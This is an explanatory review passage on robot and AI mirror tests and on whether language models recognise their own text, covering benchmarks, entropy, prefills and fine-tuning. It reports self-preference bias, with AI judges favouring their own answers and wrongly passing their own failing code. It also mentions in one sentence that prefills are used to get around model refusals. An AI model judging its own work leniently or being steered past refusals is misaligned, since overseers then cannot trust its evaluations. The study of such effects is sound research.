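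Here, the designers supplied a network they had already trained to recognise when a visible movement fits the robot's own action. At the mirror, the robot learned where its hand would appear for each position of its arm. The designers kept the scene simple because the program could follow only one moving thing at a time. Lanillos and colleagues acknowledge that the program would classify a perfectly synchronised impostor as "self", but point out that people, too, feel in control of an arm that always moves as they intend. That is fair, but a person has other ways of finding out that the arm belongs to somebody else, which TIAGo lacked.

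*BrainCog* (2022) describes a harder test designed by Yi Zeng's group in China. Three identical robots move their arms at random in front of one mirror at the same time. During training, each robot learns how the angle of its arm corresponds to the angle it sees. During the test, it predicts how its next movement should look and picks the reflection that fits best. Because the robots are identical, none of them can succeed by knowing its own appearance. The robots learned the correspondence between the angles, but the designers supplied the plan of comparing a prediction with an image. Again, the test does not involve a mark.

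Other researchers use the name "mirror test" for different tasks. *Body Discovery of Embodied AI* (2025) includes a simulation that requires an agent to detect both its original bodies and their reflections. In another of Scassellati's projects at Yale, Justin Hart taught a robot to use a mirror to work out where objects are. The robot learned where to expect its hand after a movement, then used the hand's reflection to infer the mirror's perspective. Hart says in Science Illustrated's *Robot learns to recognise itself in a mirror* that this is a test of spatial reasoning and differs from Gallup's test. This instrumental mirror use is similar to what the Shanghai laboratory taught its monkeys in 2017. The monkeys went on to inspect themselves, but the robot had been given no reason to do so.

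### A robot that reaches for a sticky note

Hoffmann, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Robot in the mirror*, came closer to the mark test with two small humanoid Nao robots. The researchers divided the test into three steps: the subject recognises that it is looking at itself, notices something unusual on its face, and reaches for it. Their robots perform only the last two steps, because the researchers assumed the first.

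The robot detects a mark by comparing its reflection with a prediction of how its face normally looks. Rather than giving it a stored picture, the designers trained a neural network on 800 images of the first robot's reflection to predict how the face should look at each angle of the head. The program subtracts the predicted image from the actual one and treats the largest unexplained patch as the mark. It also has to learn which parts of the face, such as the eyes, are hard to predict even without a mark, and allow for them. When the researchers left out this correction in simulation, much of the face looked unusual and the program could not isolate the mark.

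Hoffmann and colleagues taught the robot to reach by moving its head and arm by hand into the right posture for marks in various places. A second network learned which posture went with which place in the image. The trained robot reached for sticky notes of different colours and sizes as the experimenters moved them around its face. The approach also worked on the second Nao, which looked very different, after they repeated the training. They show example trials but give no success rate for the reaching. They say the robot passes while "side-stepping some of the components needed by engineering them".

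Because the first step is missing, the Nao would presumably fail the control that a trained monkey in Shanghai passed when it met a companion with a marked face. If you replaced the mirror with an identical Nao that had a sticky note on its forehead, the program would compare that face with its prediction, find the note and send the arm to the robot's own forehead.

Hoffmann and colleagues also note that rewarding animals for touching the mark may let them pass without recognising themselves or noticing anything unusual about their faces. Their robot demonstrates how a subject could skip self-recognition. It doesn't show that the Shanghai monkeys did so, and the control with the marked companion is some evidence that they did not.

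Some designers have also built in the reasoning. Hoffmann and colleagues mention another Nao whose engineers used formal logic to make it pass. In 2021, Arianna Pipitone and Antonio Chella reported a robot that passed by "inner speech", putting what it perceived into words and reasoning from them. In *MirrorBench*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) criticize robot studies for typically simplifying the test or giving the robot strong prior knowledge. If the designers write in a rule that an image which copies the robot is the robot, they have done the hard part before the robot faces the mirror, and it makes little difference whether the robot applies the rule in symbols or in sentences.

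### What a simple machine can prove

The engineer Pentti Haikonen has argued that a simple machine can pass the mirror test without being aware of itself, so a pass does not prove self-awareness. Lanillos and colleagues more cautiously suggest that a subject can pass part of the test without being self-conscious, and add that robots still cannot pass the original test as animals do.

Haikonen seems right that touching the mark does not prove self-awareness. A Nao robot with two small networks reaches for a mark on its face that it can see only in a mirror, yet hardly anybody thinks the robot is aware of itself.

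The robots' mechanisms are fully described and are enough for particular parts of the test. This makes the robots a "plausibility proof", but, like Epstein's pigeons, they don't show that chimpanzees pass in the same way. Outside the test, none of the robots did anything comparable to a chimpanzee picking its teeth in the mirror.

People who build such robots to study mechanisms can accept most of this. Lanillos and colleagues agree with Anderson and Gallup that a robot's programmed performance need not rely on the same mechanisms as an animal's. They present their robot as a model of the unconscious body perception that underlies self-recognition, and do not claim it has the awareness that some psychologists infer from passing the test.

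Hoffmann and colleagues use the robot to find out what has to happen between seeing the mark and touching it, rather than to score a pass or fail, since an engineer can arrange a pass in many ways. They then suggest what to measure in animals and children. For example, they suggest using a distorting mirror. If a child's hand goes off course, she is probably guiding it by the image. If it goes straight to the mark, she may have noticed that the mark is next to her nose and used her knowledge of her own face to reach it.

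An experiment like this could help test Epstein and Koerner's prediction about how chimpanzees learn to guide their hands, and work out what infants gained from practising with vibrating discs.

### Models that nobody built for the mirror

A vision-language model is a program that takes in images and text and produces text. It can control a robot or a simulated body if its output includes the next action. Unlike Nico's program, the best-known models are general-purpose, and the researchers who put them in front of mirrors in 2026 did not train them for the task. But a pass would not be quite spontaneous, because the models' training data contain many descriptions of mirrors and very likely of the mirror test itself.

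In MirrorBench, a simulated body with a mark on it faces a mirror, and the model controls one hand. At each step, the model receives an image from a fixed camera and moves the hand in one of six directions. It succeeds if the hand gets close enough to the mark in at most ten more moves than the shortest route takes. Guo and colleagues tested 18 models, none newer than 2025. People given the same images and controls succeeded every time.

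The scenes stay the same at all four levels of difficulty, while the instructions reveal less and less. These are the success rates of the three models that did best when they knew about the mirror:

| What the instructions reveal | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a mirror, and here is how to reason about it step by step | 50% | 44% | 19% |
| There is a mirror | 9% | 24% | 27% |
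| Nothing about the mirror | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Nothing about the mirror, or about the mark being on the agent's own body | 3% | 0% | 0% |

No model ever succeeded at the third level. The 3% success rate at the fourth is not much better than the 1.5% that random movement achieved across the benchmark. Like Epstein's lessons for pigeons, the most detailed instructions supply the method for using the mirror and leave the subject to apply it. Even with that help, the best model failed half the time.

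Guo and colleagues conclude that the models lack the self-representation the harder levels demand. That may be true, but the scores don't show it, because the models had already stopped succeeding at the third level, where the instructions no longer mentioned the mirror but still revealed that the mark was on the agent's own body. The fourth level hid that fact too, which did no further harm to the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, it closed 5% of the distance to the mark at the third level and 25% at the fourth.

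The models seem to have trouble mainly with how mirrors work, rather than with the concept of self. Guo and colleagues find that a model often keeps steering the hand towards the reflected body, which explains why many models did worse than random movement. The marmosets that licked the reflection of chocolate-flavoured cream made the same mistake. This mistake shows that the subject has misjudged where something is, but it doesn't show what concept of itself the subject has.

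Newer models may be better at this, although the evidence comes from a different task. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well simulated robots handled ordinary objects with mirrors around the workspace. It did not test self-recognition. The study compared four robot-control models with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, and all five did worse near mirrors. Astra's success rate fell the least, from 65% without a mirror to 62.5% with one upright mirror and 47.5% on a mirrored tabletop. The worst-affected model fell from 67% to 4% on the tabletop.

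For two of the robot-control models, the researchers also swapped the upright mirrors for plain panels of the same shape. The robots failed more often with the mirrors than with the panels, so physical obstruction does not explain all the failures. Some robots reached towards reflected objects, as the models in MirrorBench had.

In another test, a panel blocked the main camera's direct view of the objects, so it could see them only in the mirror. Astra completed one of five trials with the original instructions, none with a brief hint about the mirror, and one with a detailed description of the scene. Hints had a much larger effect in MirrorBench, but five trials are too few to establish a difference. The robot's wrist cameras could also see some of the objects directly.

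### Finding out your own colour

In *MIRROR on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, 2026), a model controls a robot in a simulated room and sees from the robot's viewpoint. It has to go to whichever of three cubes matches the colour of the robot's body, which it can see only in a mirror. The test uses no mark and requires no reaching. The researchers ran eight models for 21 episodes in each of five conditions. A model that picked a cube at random would be right a third of the time.

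With an ordinary mirror, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly in 19 of 21 episodes and Qwen 3.6 Plus in 15. Other models did much worse, and the weakest, Ministral 3 14B, chose correctly in only two. Its score is low partly because it ran out of steps in some episodes, which counts as a failure and can put a model well below chance.

The most useful control removes the mirror. Without it, Qwen's score fell from 15 to 3, which is good evidence that it had been using the reflection. Claude's fell from 19 to 11, so the mirror helped Claude too. Guessing would give about seven correct choices on average, so 11 is surprisingly high for a model with no way of knowing the answer, though it could still be luck. The mirror made hardly any difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which made nine correct choices with it and eight without it. Without this control, Gemini's nine correct choices could have been mistaken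 for a weak ability to recognize itself.

Claude also named a body colour in every episode without a mirror, although nothing in the room could have revealed its colour. Ziliotto and colleagues reasonably conclude that fluent talk about oneself is not evidence of self-recognition. But they may have encouraged such talk by telling the model to identify its colour "using mirror evidence" even when there was no mirror.

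The wording also weakens the claim that models discovered the mirror. The researchers left the reflective surface unlabelled so that a model would have to identify it as a mirror. But instructions to use mirror evidence prompt a model to look for one, so the main condition is closer to MirrorBench's second level than its third.

Another condition kept the mirror but began the instructions with a false statement of the robot's colour. Claude's score dropped from 19 to 3, even though the mirror came into view in every episode, while GPT-5.1 scored 11 with and without the false statement. Ziliotto and colleagues treat this as a test of whether a model relies more on what it sees than on what it has read about itself. It may also measure obedience, because developers train these models to follow their opening instructions, and a model could treat "you are a red robot" as an instruction to play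 a red robot.

In the fifth condition, clutter and other robots partly hid the reflection, and the model had to name its own colour without choosing a cube. Claude got 10 of 21 right, and no other model got more than five. Ziliotto and colleagues attribute the low scores to the obstructed view. But they told the models to explore the room and observe the other robots, and asked them to identify themselves only through a field to fill in with each reply. Many episodes ended without an answer about colour, perhaps because the models had hardly been asked for one.

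The remaining condition comes closest to Nico's experiment. The room contained between one and six other robots, some of which could be the same colour as the model's own. Ziliotto and colleagues hoped that a successful model would notice which reflection moved when it moved. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 15 correct choices, six more than when its robot was alone in the room. There is no obvious reason why adding other robots should help, so an increase this large suggests that 21 episodes give only a rough measure of what a model can do.

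Even a perfect score would not show that a model had matched movements as Nico did. Nico identified the arm in the mirror as its own by comparing its motor commands with the arm's movement about nine times a second. These models received one still image per step, and could compare it only with short written notes about earlier steps. They could make up for this with what they had learned about mirrors in training, which Ziliotto and colleagues concede they cannot remove. To pass, a model may only need to have read that the figure facing you in a mirror is you.

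## Whether language models recognise their own text without targeted training

A language model has no body to mark, but researchers can show it text it wrote earlier. Own-text recognition is the ability to tell that text from text by people or other models. A model normally carries no memory from one conversation to the next, so it has to judge whether it wrote an old answer by how the answer is written.

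Studies disagree on whether language models can recognise their own text without targeted training. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 could reliably tell its own text from people's, while others have found models doing no better than chance. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers ask the question.

### Pairs, single texts and the score to beat

In the paired format, researchers show a model two texts and ask it to pick the one it wrote. Guessing is right 50% of the time. Many models tend to favour either the first or the second text because of its position, so careful researchers show each pair in both orders.

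In the single-text format, a model reads one text and answers whether it wrote that text. The score it can get without recognising anything depends on the mix of texts. If the model and nine others wrote equal shares, always answering "not mine" is right 90% of the time. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by averaging a model's accuracy on its own texts with its accuracy on other models' texts, so that always answering "not mine" scores 50%.

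In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested whether ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, could recognise their own text. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, which made two collections of 1,000. Every model then judged whether it had written each text. Average accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones. Because each model wrote only a tenth of the texts, it would have scored 90% by always denying authorship. The best score on either collection was exactly 90.0%.

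The models failed in opposite ways. DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never claimed a text as their own, while GLM claimed nearly half of them. The lowest score was 11.4%, on the long texts. Only a model that claimed nearly all of those texts could score that low, and Gemini was the one that claimed most of them.

A model that always denies writing a text may still have some ability to recognise its own. Suppose the wording of a text makes it three times as likely to be the model's own as somebody else's. In a pair, a model using that evidence would be right three times in four. With ten equally likely authors, the odds start at 9 to 1 against, so the same evidence still leaves the text three times as likely to be somebody else's, and the model should answer no. A model with a modest ability could therefore do well on pairs and deny writing any of the texts in Bai and colleagues' test.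 They did not tell the models about the ten authors in the main version, but telling them in another version hardly changed the results.

Bai and colleagues also gave each model the list of ten names and asked which had written each text. Accuracy was between 10% and 11%, compared with 10% for random guessing. Only five models ever named themselves on the short texts, and only four on the long ones. GPT-4.1 consistently named itself in both collections, but other models also named GPT-4.1 far too often, regardless of who had written the text. GPT-4.1 could therefore have identified its own texts correctly just by naming GPT-4.1 for most texts.

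This version also tests whether a model knows what it is called. In one reasoning trace, GPT-5 dismissed "gpt-5" as the name of something not yet released. GLM, asked who it was, identified itself as Claude half the time. Neither mistake shows much about whether the model could recognise its own writing, which it might do without knowing its name.

### Picking the better answer

In the naming test, the models named a GPT or Claude model as the writer in 94.0% of answers on short texts and 97.7% on long ones, though GPT and Claude models had written 40% of the texts. In the reasoning traces that Bai and colleagues could read, the models often associated good writing with GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini. They seem to have judged how good a text was and then credited it to a model with a matching reputation.

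Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, had found something similar with ten earlier models. They based their test on the security questions that services use to check a customer's identity. Each model wrote questions whose answers should help it recognise itself. All ten models answered the questions without being told their purpose, and each then had to pick its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

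Davidson and colleagues concluded that language models asked to pick out their own answers were choosing the answer they judged best, whoever wrote it. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time. A model that could not tell the two apart would choose its own about 50% of the time, so GPT-3.5 evidently could tell them apart but tended to claim the wrong one. The pattern stayed much the same when the researchers asked the models which answer they preferred, without mentioning authorship.

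On some questions, individual models identified their own answers with accuracy above 90%. These answers often contained a distinctive opening, a refusal or unusual formatting. No more than five of the ten models exceeded 70% accuracy on any one question, and models did no better on questions they had written themselves.

Those models are long out of date, but newer ones also prefer good answers. St. Amand and colleagues tested 21 models, none newer than 2025, on summaries, conversation, safety questions and computer code. They measured each model's general quality by its rating on Arena, a public site where people vote between pairs of answers. Models were very good at recognising their own text when the alternative came from a weaker model, but fell below chance when it came from a stronger one. The gap between the two models' ratings accounted for roughly a quarter to a third of the variation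 in each model's accuracy.

To see what remained once the gap was gone, they estimated how each model would do against an author with the same rating. In pairs, 21 of 23 model configurations came out above 50%, 17 of them by more than sampling error would explain. These are the estimates for five of the models:

| Model | Picking from a pair | Judging a single text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78% | 51% |
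| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 44% | 46% |

The models rank quite differently in the two columns, whereas a single underlying ability should put them in roughly the same order. This difference supports St. Amand and colleagues' view that any one measurement holds only for the format that produced it. Their results also explain much of the disagreement among earlier studies, which used different formats, kinds of text and rival authors.

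The estimates do not fully rule out quality as an explanation. An Arena rating reflects what people prefer on average, and a model may rate its own style more highly than people do. It would then choose its own text over that of an equally rated model because it judged the text better, without recognising it. In pairs, how often a model labelled its own text as its own explained between 61% and 89% of the variation in how often it preferred that text, depending on the kind of text. This could be because models label the text they prefer as their own, or because they prefer text they recognise.

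### Length, style and the base model

A model might also succeed by relying on superficial cues. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, checked whether a small model from Meta used such cues. They compared the base model, which was trained only to continue text, with the instruct model, which had also been through post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant.

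When the instruct model was shown its own text paired with a person's, it picked its own in all four collections Ackerman and Panickssery used. But its texts were usually longer, and it was using length as a cue. When the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same length, the model could still tell its writing from people's, though mostly less well. It lost most or all of its ability to tell its writing from other assistants'.

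Length is partly a legitimate cue, since a person who knows she writes long emails can fairly use that to pick out her own. The base model also responded to differences in length, but it attributed the longer text to somebody else when the text was its own. The instruct model got the direction right, which suggests it had learned something true about how it writes. Trimming the texts removed the length cue and showed that the instruct model's remaining knowledge of its writing was too general to distinguish it from its competitors'.

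On single texts the instruct model scored 57%, 61%, 52% and 66% in the four collections, and only the 52% was indistinguishable from chance. The base model scored between 48.5% and 50.3%. The scoring was generous, because the instruct model was marked correct whenever it gave "yes" a higher probability after its own text than after the other author's, even if it would have answered "no" to both. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Surgery*, tested three unmodified models of about the same size on single texts and found average accuracies of 39% to 49%.

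Zhou and colleagues argue that such models can distinguish their own text internally but fail to express it. They found that a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, have a different structure for its own writing than for other authors'. But a model will process any two styles differently, so this does not show that it represents one of them as its own. Their plots for one model are more suggestive. In them, asking about authorship sharpened the boundary between the model's own text and everyone else's, and blurred the boundary between human and ChatGPT text.

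Ackerman and Panickssery have stronger evidence, because they changed the model's activations and measured the effect on its answers. Using pairs of texts that the instruct model had judged correctly, they subtracted its average activations for the human texts from those for its own texts to get a direction. At the right strength and layer, adding this direction made the model claim to have written every text in a test set, whoever had written it, and subtracting it made the model deny writing any of them. Removing the direction cut the rate of claims from about 50% to under 30%. When they added it only to the activations for the text being judged, and not to those for the model's answer, the model tended to treat that text as its own.

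So the instruct model uses something like this direction when it claims authorship, but it is less certain what the direction represents. The texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, and those that activated it least were unpleasant or highly technical. The direction could equally represent "text I wrote" or "text of the sort an assistant writes". The second reading fits the results on the trimmed pairs better, since the model could tell its own text from people's but hardly from other assistants'.

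### Less uncertainty about its own text

Text that a model wrote should also be easy for it to predict, and a feeling of familiarity, so to speak, might be enough to pass. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this without asking the models anything. At every point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The entropy of those probabilities measures how uncertain it is:

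H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over all possible tokens, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. H is 0 if the model gives one token a probability of 1, and about 0.69 if it gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each.

G. and Lindsey had five post-trained models from different developers answer the same 20 prompts, then had each model read all the answers. Every model had lower average entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. Because this held for all five, the result can't be explained by one model writing more predictable text than the rest.

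The effect depends on model size. It was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion, which is equivalent to narrowing the choice of next token by between a tenth and a third.

Self-recognition also depends on post-training. G. and Lindsey examined one 32-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3, at successive stages of training. The base model showed no gap between its own text and other models' text. A gap appeared after the first stage of post-training, in which the model learns to imitate example replies, but only when the text was placed where an assistant's reply would normally go. After the second stage, which uses pairs of better and worse replies, the gap also appeared in other positions. It widened after the third stage, which rewards answers that a program can check.

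Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that a model learns to recognise its writing from exposure to its own outputs during post-training. The OLMo-3 result complicates this explanation, because the first two stages do not require the model to train on text it has just produced. Learning to write in a style may be enough to make that style familiar to the model.

G. and Lindsey call the drop in entropy implicit recognition, which seems too strong a term. They found that even base models become more certain after a run of unsurprising tokens, and they allow that post-training may simply amplify this. If so, a model would be more confident about the next token after predictable text, without anything in it identifying that text as its own. The same doubt applied to the label "self" in Nico's program.

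Familiarity does not fully explain how models answer questions about authorship. Ackerman and Panickssery found that a text's predictability to their model had little to do with whether the model claimed to have written it, and that relying on predictability would usually have made its answers more accurate. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) reports that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 almost never claimed famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence, although its entropy when reading them was very low. Because the model could presumably tell who wrote these passages, a better test would use text that it had memorised but could not attribute to anyone.

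### One model, many characters

In his main experiment, G. tested what happens when the same model writes in character. He instructed Llama to play 22 characters, including a pirate, a librarian and a dragon, and had each write one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles. The model then judged who had written the summaries, both as each character and as its ordinary self, the Assistant.

Answering as the Assistant, the model gave a probability of about 0.85 to having written the Assistant's summaries and nearly zero to having written people's. It gave 0.89 for summaries it had written as a librarian and 0.05 for those it had written as a pirate, though it used the same parameters for all three. It was about as willing to claim a base model's summaries as to claim its own. It seems to recognise a manner of writing, and G. describes the task as really being Assistant-recognition.

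Claims between characters were not symmetric. As the pirate, the model claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, but as the dragon it claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30. For the more colourful characters, the best predictor of whether the model would claim a text was how much more certain it was when reading the text in character than as the Assistant. G. also tried each of the other characters in place of the Assistant, and none predicted the claims as well across the colourful characters.

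He suggests that the model weighs two hypotheses, that the current character wrote the text and that the Assistant did. He acknowledges that this is speculative, and the evidence comes from one model. If he is right, post-training has given the model a default character that it compares other characters with. That makes it harder to say what a correct answer would be. The Assistant was wrong to disown the pirate's summaries if "you" means the program, since the same program wrote them, but right if "you" means the character.

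### Words put in a model's mouth

All of these tests present text to a model outside the context in which the text was written. A model might have better evidence within a conversation, because it may be able to compare the text in its reply with what it was about to write. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested this on several versions of Claude, Anthropic's model.

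An experimenter showed Claude a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. Instead of letting Claude answer, he filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as though Claude had written it. Developers call this a prefill. When he then asked whether Claude had meant to say "bread", it usually replied that the word had been an accident.

Claude could have worked this out by rereading the conversation and noticing that "bread" made no sense. Lindsey tested whether it also used its earlier activations by adding a pattern representing bread to them while Claude was reading the sentence before the prefilled word. Claude became more likely to accept the word as intentional, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it. Adding a pattern for a different word, or adding the bread pattern after the prefilled word, did not have the same effect. The effect was strongest in Claude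 Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested.

G. and Lindsey asked Llama to think of a food and describe it, then to report whether the beginning of its answer had been prefilled. When Llama had chosen its own food, they replaced its stored activations for the question with those for a request to describe haggis. Llama then reported a prefill that hadn't happened. The swap could produce such false reports on all eight topics they tried. On five topics, the reverse swap made Llama accept prefilled text as its own.

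These results are harder to attribute to style, length or quality, because the experiments kept the text the same and changed only the record of what the model had been about to write. Comparing a plan with its outcome, much as Nico's program did, is a different ability from recognising old text. In Llama, the comparison did not depend on the activations that track how surprising a text is, so a model could be good at detecting prefills and bad at recognising an essay it wrote last week. Lindsey stresses that such abilities are still very unreliable.

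### Whether any model counts as untrained

Nobody trained these models to recognise their own writing, so their successes are spontaneous by the standard applied to animals. But post-training gives a model a consistent way of writing and a lot of practice at it. The closest animal comparison may be the time Gallup's chimpanzees spent with a mirror, which gave them the chance to learn what the test required without any reward.

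Prefills are a less clear case. People use them to get around a model's refusals, and Lindsey notes that Anthropic trains Claude to resist this, which has made it fairly good at spotting replies that are out of character. This training teaches one of the skills his test requires, although the developers had a different purpose.

A base model is a poor equivalent of an untrained monkey. It often answers questions badly, so its failure to say which text it wrote may show only that it is bad at answering. The entropy measurements avoid this problem because they require no answer, and they also showed no sign of recognition in base models. However, a base model may have nothing to recognise that is comparable to the face a monkey has before training, because it continues any text, whether a legal contract or a love letter, in that text's style and has no settled style of its own.

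Even a base model may have learned information relevant to the test, because its training data can include text by other models and remarks about how they write. GPT-5 once attributed a text by Gemini to Claude because the text contained a "not merely X but Y" construction, which GPT-5 described as typical of Claude. Gemini used "not merely" more than any other model in the study.

Post-training can also hide a model's ability to recognise its own text. In one trace, GPT-5 leaned towards "no" because claiming authorship without certainty seemed a bad idea, so its answer reflected caution as much as recognition. Bai and colleagues say developers may deliberately train commercial models not to recognise themselves, to avoid giving the impression of self-consciousness. They have no direct evidence of this, but while it remains possible, a commercial model's denials are weak evidence that it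 can't recognise its text.

The most informative comparisons are therefore probably between versions of one model whose training is public. Researchers could ask the OLMo-3 checkpoint from each training stage which texts it wrote, and see whether correct claims of authorship appear at the same stage as the drop in entropy. They could also post-train several copies of one base model to write in different but equally helpful ways, and test whether each copy can pick out its own answers from the others', which a model that only recognises assistants in general could not do.

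## Fine-tuning language models to recognise their own text

A model that denies writing a text may not recognise it, or may only be cautious about claiming it. Fine-tuning removes some of this uncertainty by training the model on many labelled examples of its own writing paired with someone else's. But this training could also teach the model what its writing looks like, much as similar training could teach it to tell Hemingway from Faulkner.

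### Training on news summaries

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) first demonstrated this in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small Llama 2 model summarise 1,000 articles from each of two news collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. The XSUM summaries were single sentences, and the CNN/DailyMail summaries were lists of three or four highlights.

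They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on pairs of summaries of the same article, one by the model and one by a person or another model. The model had to answer "1" or "2" to identify the one it had written. They trained on 500 articles from one collection and kept the other 500 for testing.

The score is the average probability that the model assigns to the right answer over both orders of each pair, so 0.5 is chance. Before training, GPT-3.5 scored 0.54 on XSUM and 0.48 on CNN/DailyMail. Training on XSUM raised its score to 0.90 on XSUM and 0.74 on CNN/DailyMail. Training on CNN/DailyMail raised its score to 0.96 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.76 on XSUM. Some of what GPT-3.5 learned therefore carried over between XSUM's single-sentence summaries and CNN/DailyMail's lists of highlights, though both summarise news.

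Panickssery and colleagues say that both models exceeded 90% accuracy, but their detailed scores for the trained Llama 2 range from 0.45 to 0.79, so the demonstration depends on GPT-3.5.

The training carried over less well to judging single summaries. After training on XSUM pairs, GPT-3.5 was much better at distinguishing its own summaries from people's (0.78, up from 0.58), but barely better at distinguishing them from GPT-4's (0.52, up from 0.50). It improved from 0.51 to 0.60 against Claude 2, whose summaries were not used in training. Some training runs also damaged the model's writing so badly that it produced summaries containing only the characters "1" and "2".

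The number of examples a model needs may help to show whether training creates the ability or brings out one the model already had. Two examples can hardly teach a model its own style, yet they raised GPT-3.5's XSUM score from 0.54 to 0.63. Much of that rise came from more consistent answers. Before training, GPT-3.5 changed its answer in 58% of XSUM pairs when the experimenters swapped the order of the summaries. After two examples, it did so in 40%. When it gave the same answer in both orders, it was right in about 64% of pairs before training, 72% after two examples and 94% after the full 500 articles. Training it to pick the summary with more vowels also made its answers about authorship more consistent, but only 62% of those consistent answers were right.

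So GPT-3.5 probably had some knowledge of its own style that two examples could bring out, and learned much more from the remaining examples. This is uncertain, because the same two examples did not improve its score on CNN/DailyMail.

### Does a model prefer what it recognises?

Panickssery and colleagues trained the models because they wanted to know why language models that act as judges tend to favour their own answers. If recognising a text makes a model prefer it, then training the model to recognise its text should also make it more biased. They asked the trained models which summary they preferred, and the two scores rose together. They also fine-tuned models on tasks unrelated to authorship, and these fell on the same line. These are some of the results for GPT-3.5:

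| What GPT-3.5 learned to pick | XSUM: recognises own | XSUM: prefers own | CNN/DailyMail: recognises own | CNN/DailyMail: prefers own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Its own summary (XSUM) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Its own summary (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| The longer summary (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| The more readable summary (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
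| Always "1" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Panickssery and colleagues take the fit as evidence that recognition causes preference, but say that their experiments cannot prove it. The row for length suggests that training a model on one question may instead have changed its answers to the others. A model trained to pick the longer summary picked somebody else's summary both when asked which it had written and when asked which it preferred. It may have kept picking the longer one, whatever the question. Heavy training on one question could easily have this effect, because for every question the model was given an article and two summaries and had to answer "1" or "2". A model trained to recognise its own summaries might likewise pick them whatever it is asked. Asking it an unrelated question, such as which summary names more places, would help to test this.

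Another of their experiments avoids the problem because it involved no training. They labelled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summaries fell from 0.73 with true labels to 0.32 with false ones. On CNN/DailyMail it fell only from 0.94 to 0.89, and the labels had no effect on Llama 2's preference in either collection.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) questions how much self-preference there is to explain. A judge that can't tell which of two answers is better will often choose its own by chance. To control for this, Roytburg and colleagues took cases where the judge's own answer was the worse one, replaced it with another model's equally poor answer, and checked whether the judge's preference changed. When they repeated the news-summary test, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured their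 own worse summaries with a probability of 47% to 50%, and the probability was 18 to 23 percentage points higher for the substitutes. Across all the tests they repeated, only about a tenth of the measured bias exceeded the level found with the substitutes, although some larger models still clearly favoured themselves on certain tasks.

The link with recognition has held up somewhat better. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had models judge whether code would pass particular tests, and a computer can check those judgments. Judges wrongly passed their own failing code 1.88 times as often as failing code from unrelated models when they identified it as their own, and 0.72 times as often when they did not. But the judges may have identified code as their own because they judged it to be good, the same ambiguity as in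 St. Amand and colleagues' results.

According to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), self-preference was no longer significant after controlling for quality and each judge's severity. Explicit authorship labels still shifted the verdicts, even when the labels were false. That agrees with GPT-4's response to swapped labels on XSUM. Telling a model that it wrote a text can evidently change its judgement, but it is much less clear that models favour their own unlabelled text because they recognise it.

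### Reading the answer from the activations

If a model already distinguishes its own text internally, as Zhou and colleagues argue, it may be possible to bring that out without fine-tuning. They think the distinction gets lost when the model turns its final-layer activations into a word, and their method tries to recover it in four steps:

1. They show the model texts whose authors they know, ask whether it wrote each one, and record its final-layer activations as a vector, h.
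2. They find the 64 main directions in the activations for the model's own texts (V_s), and do the same for the other texts (V_o).
3. For a new text, they calculate how strongly h projects onto each set, E_s = ‖V_sᵀh‖ and E_o = ‖V_oᵀh‖. If E_s is larger, they classify the text as the model's own.
4. They add a large vector to h that pushes the model towards the matching answer, "yes" or "no".

Average accuracy on single texts rose from 39% to 83% for a Qwen model, from 49% to 66% for a Llama model and from 49% to 88% for a DeepSeek model. Qwen could distinguish its own texts from people's almost perfectly, but was right only 66% of the time when the other texts came from Llama. The method also worked to some extent when Zhou and colleagues built V_o from ChatGPT's texts alone and tested texts by other models.

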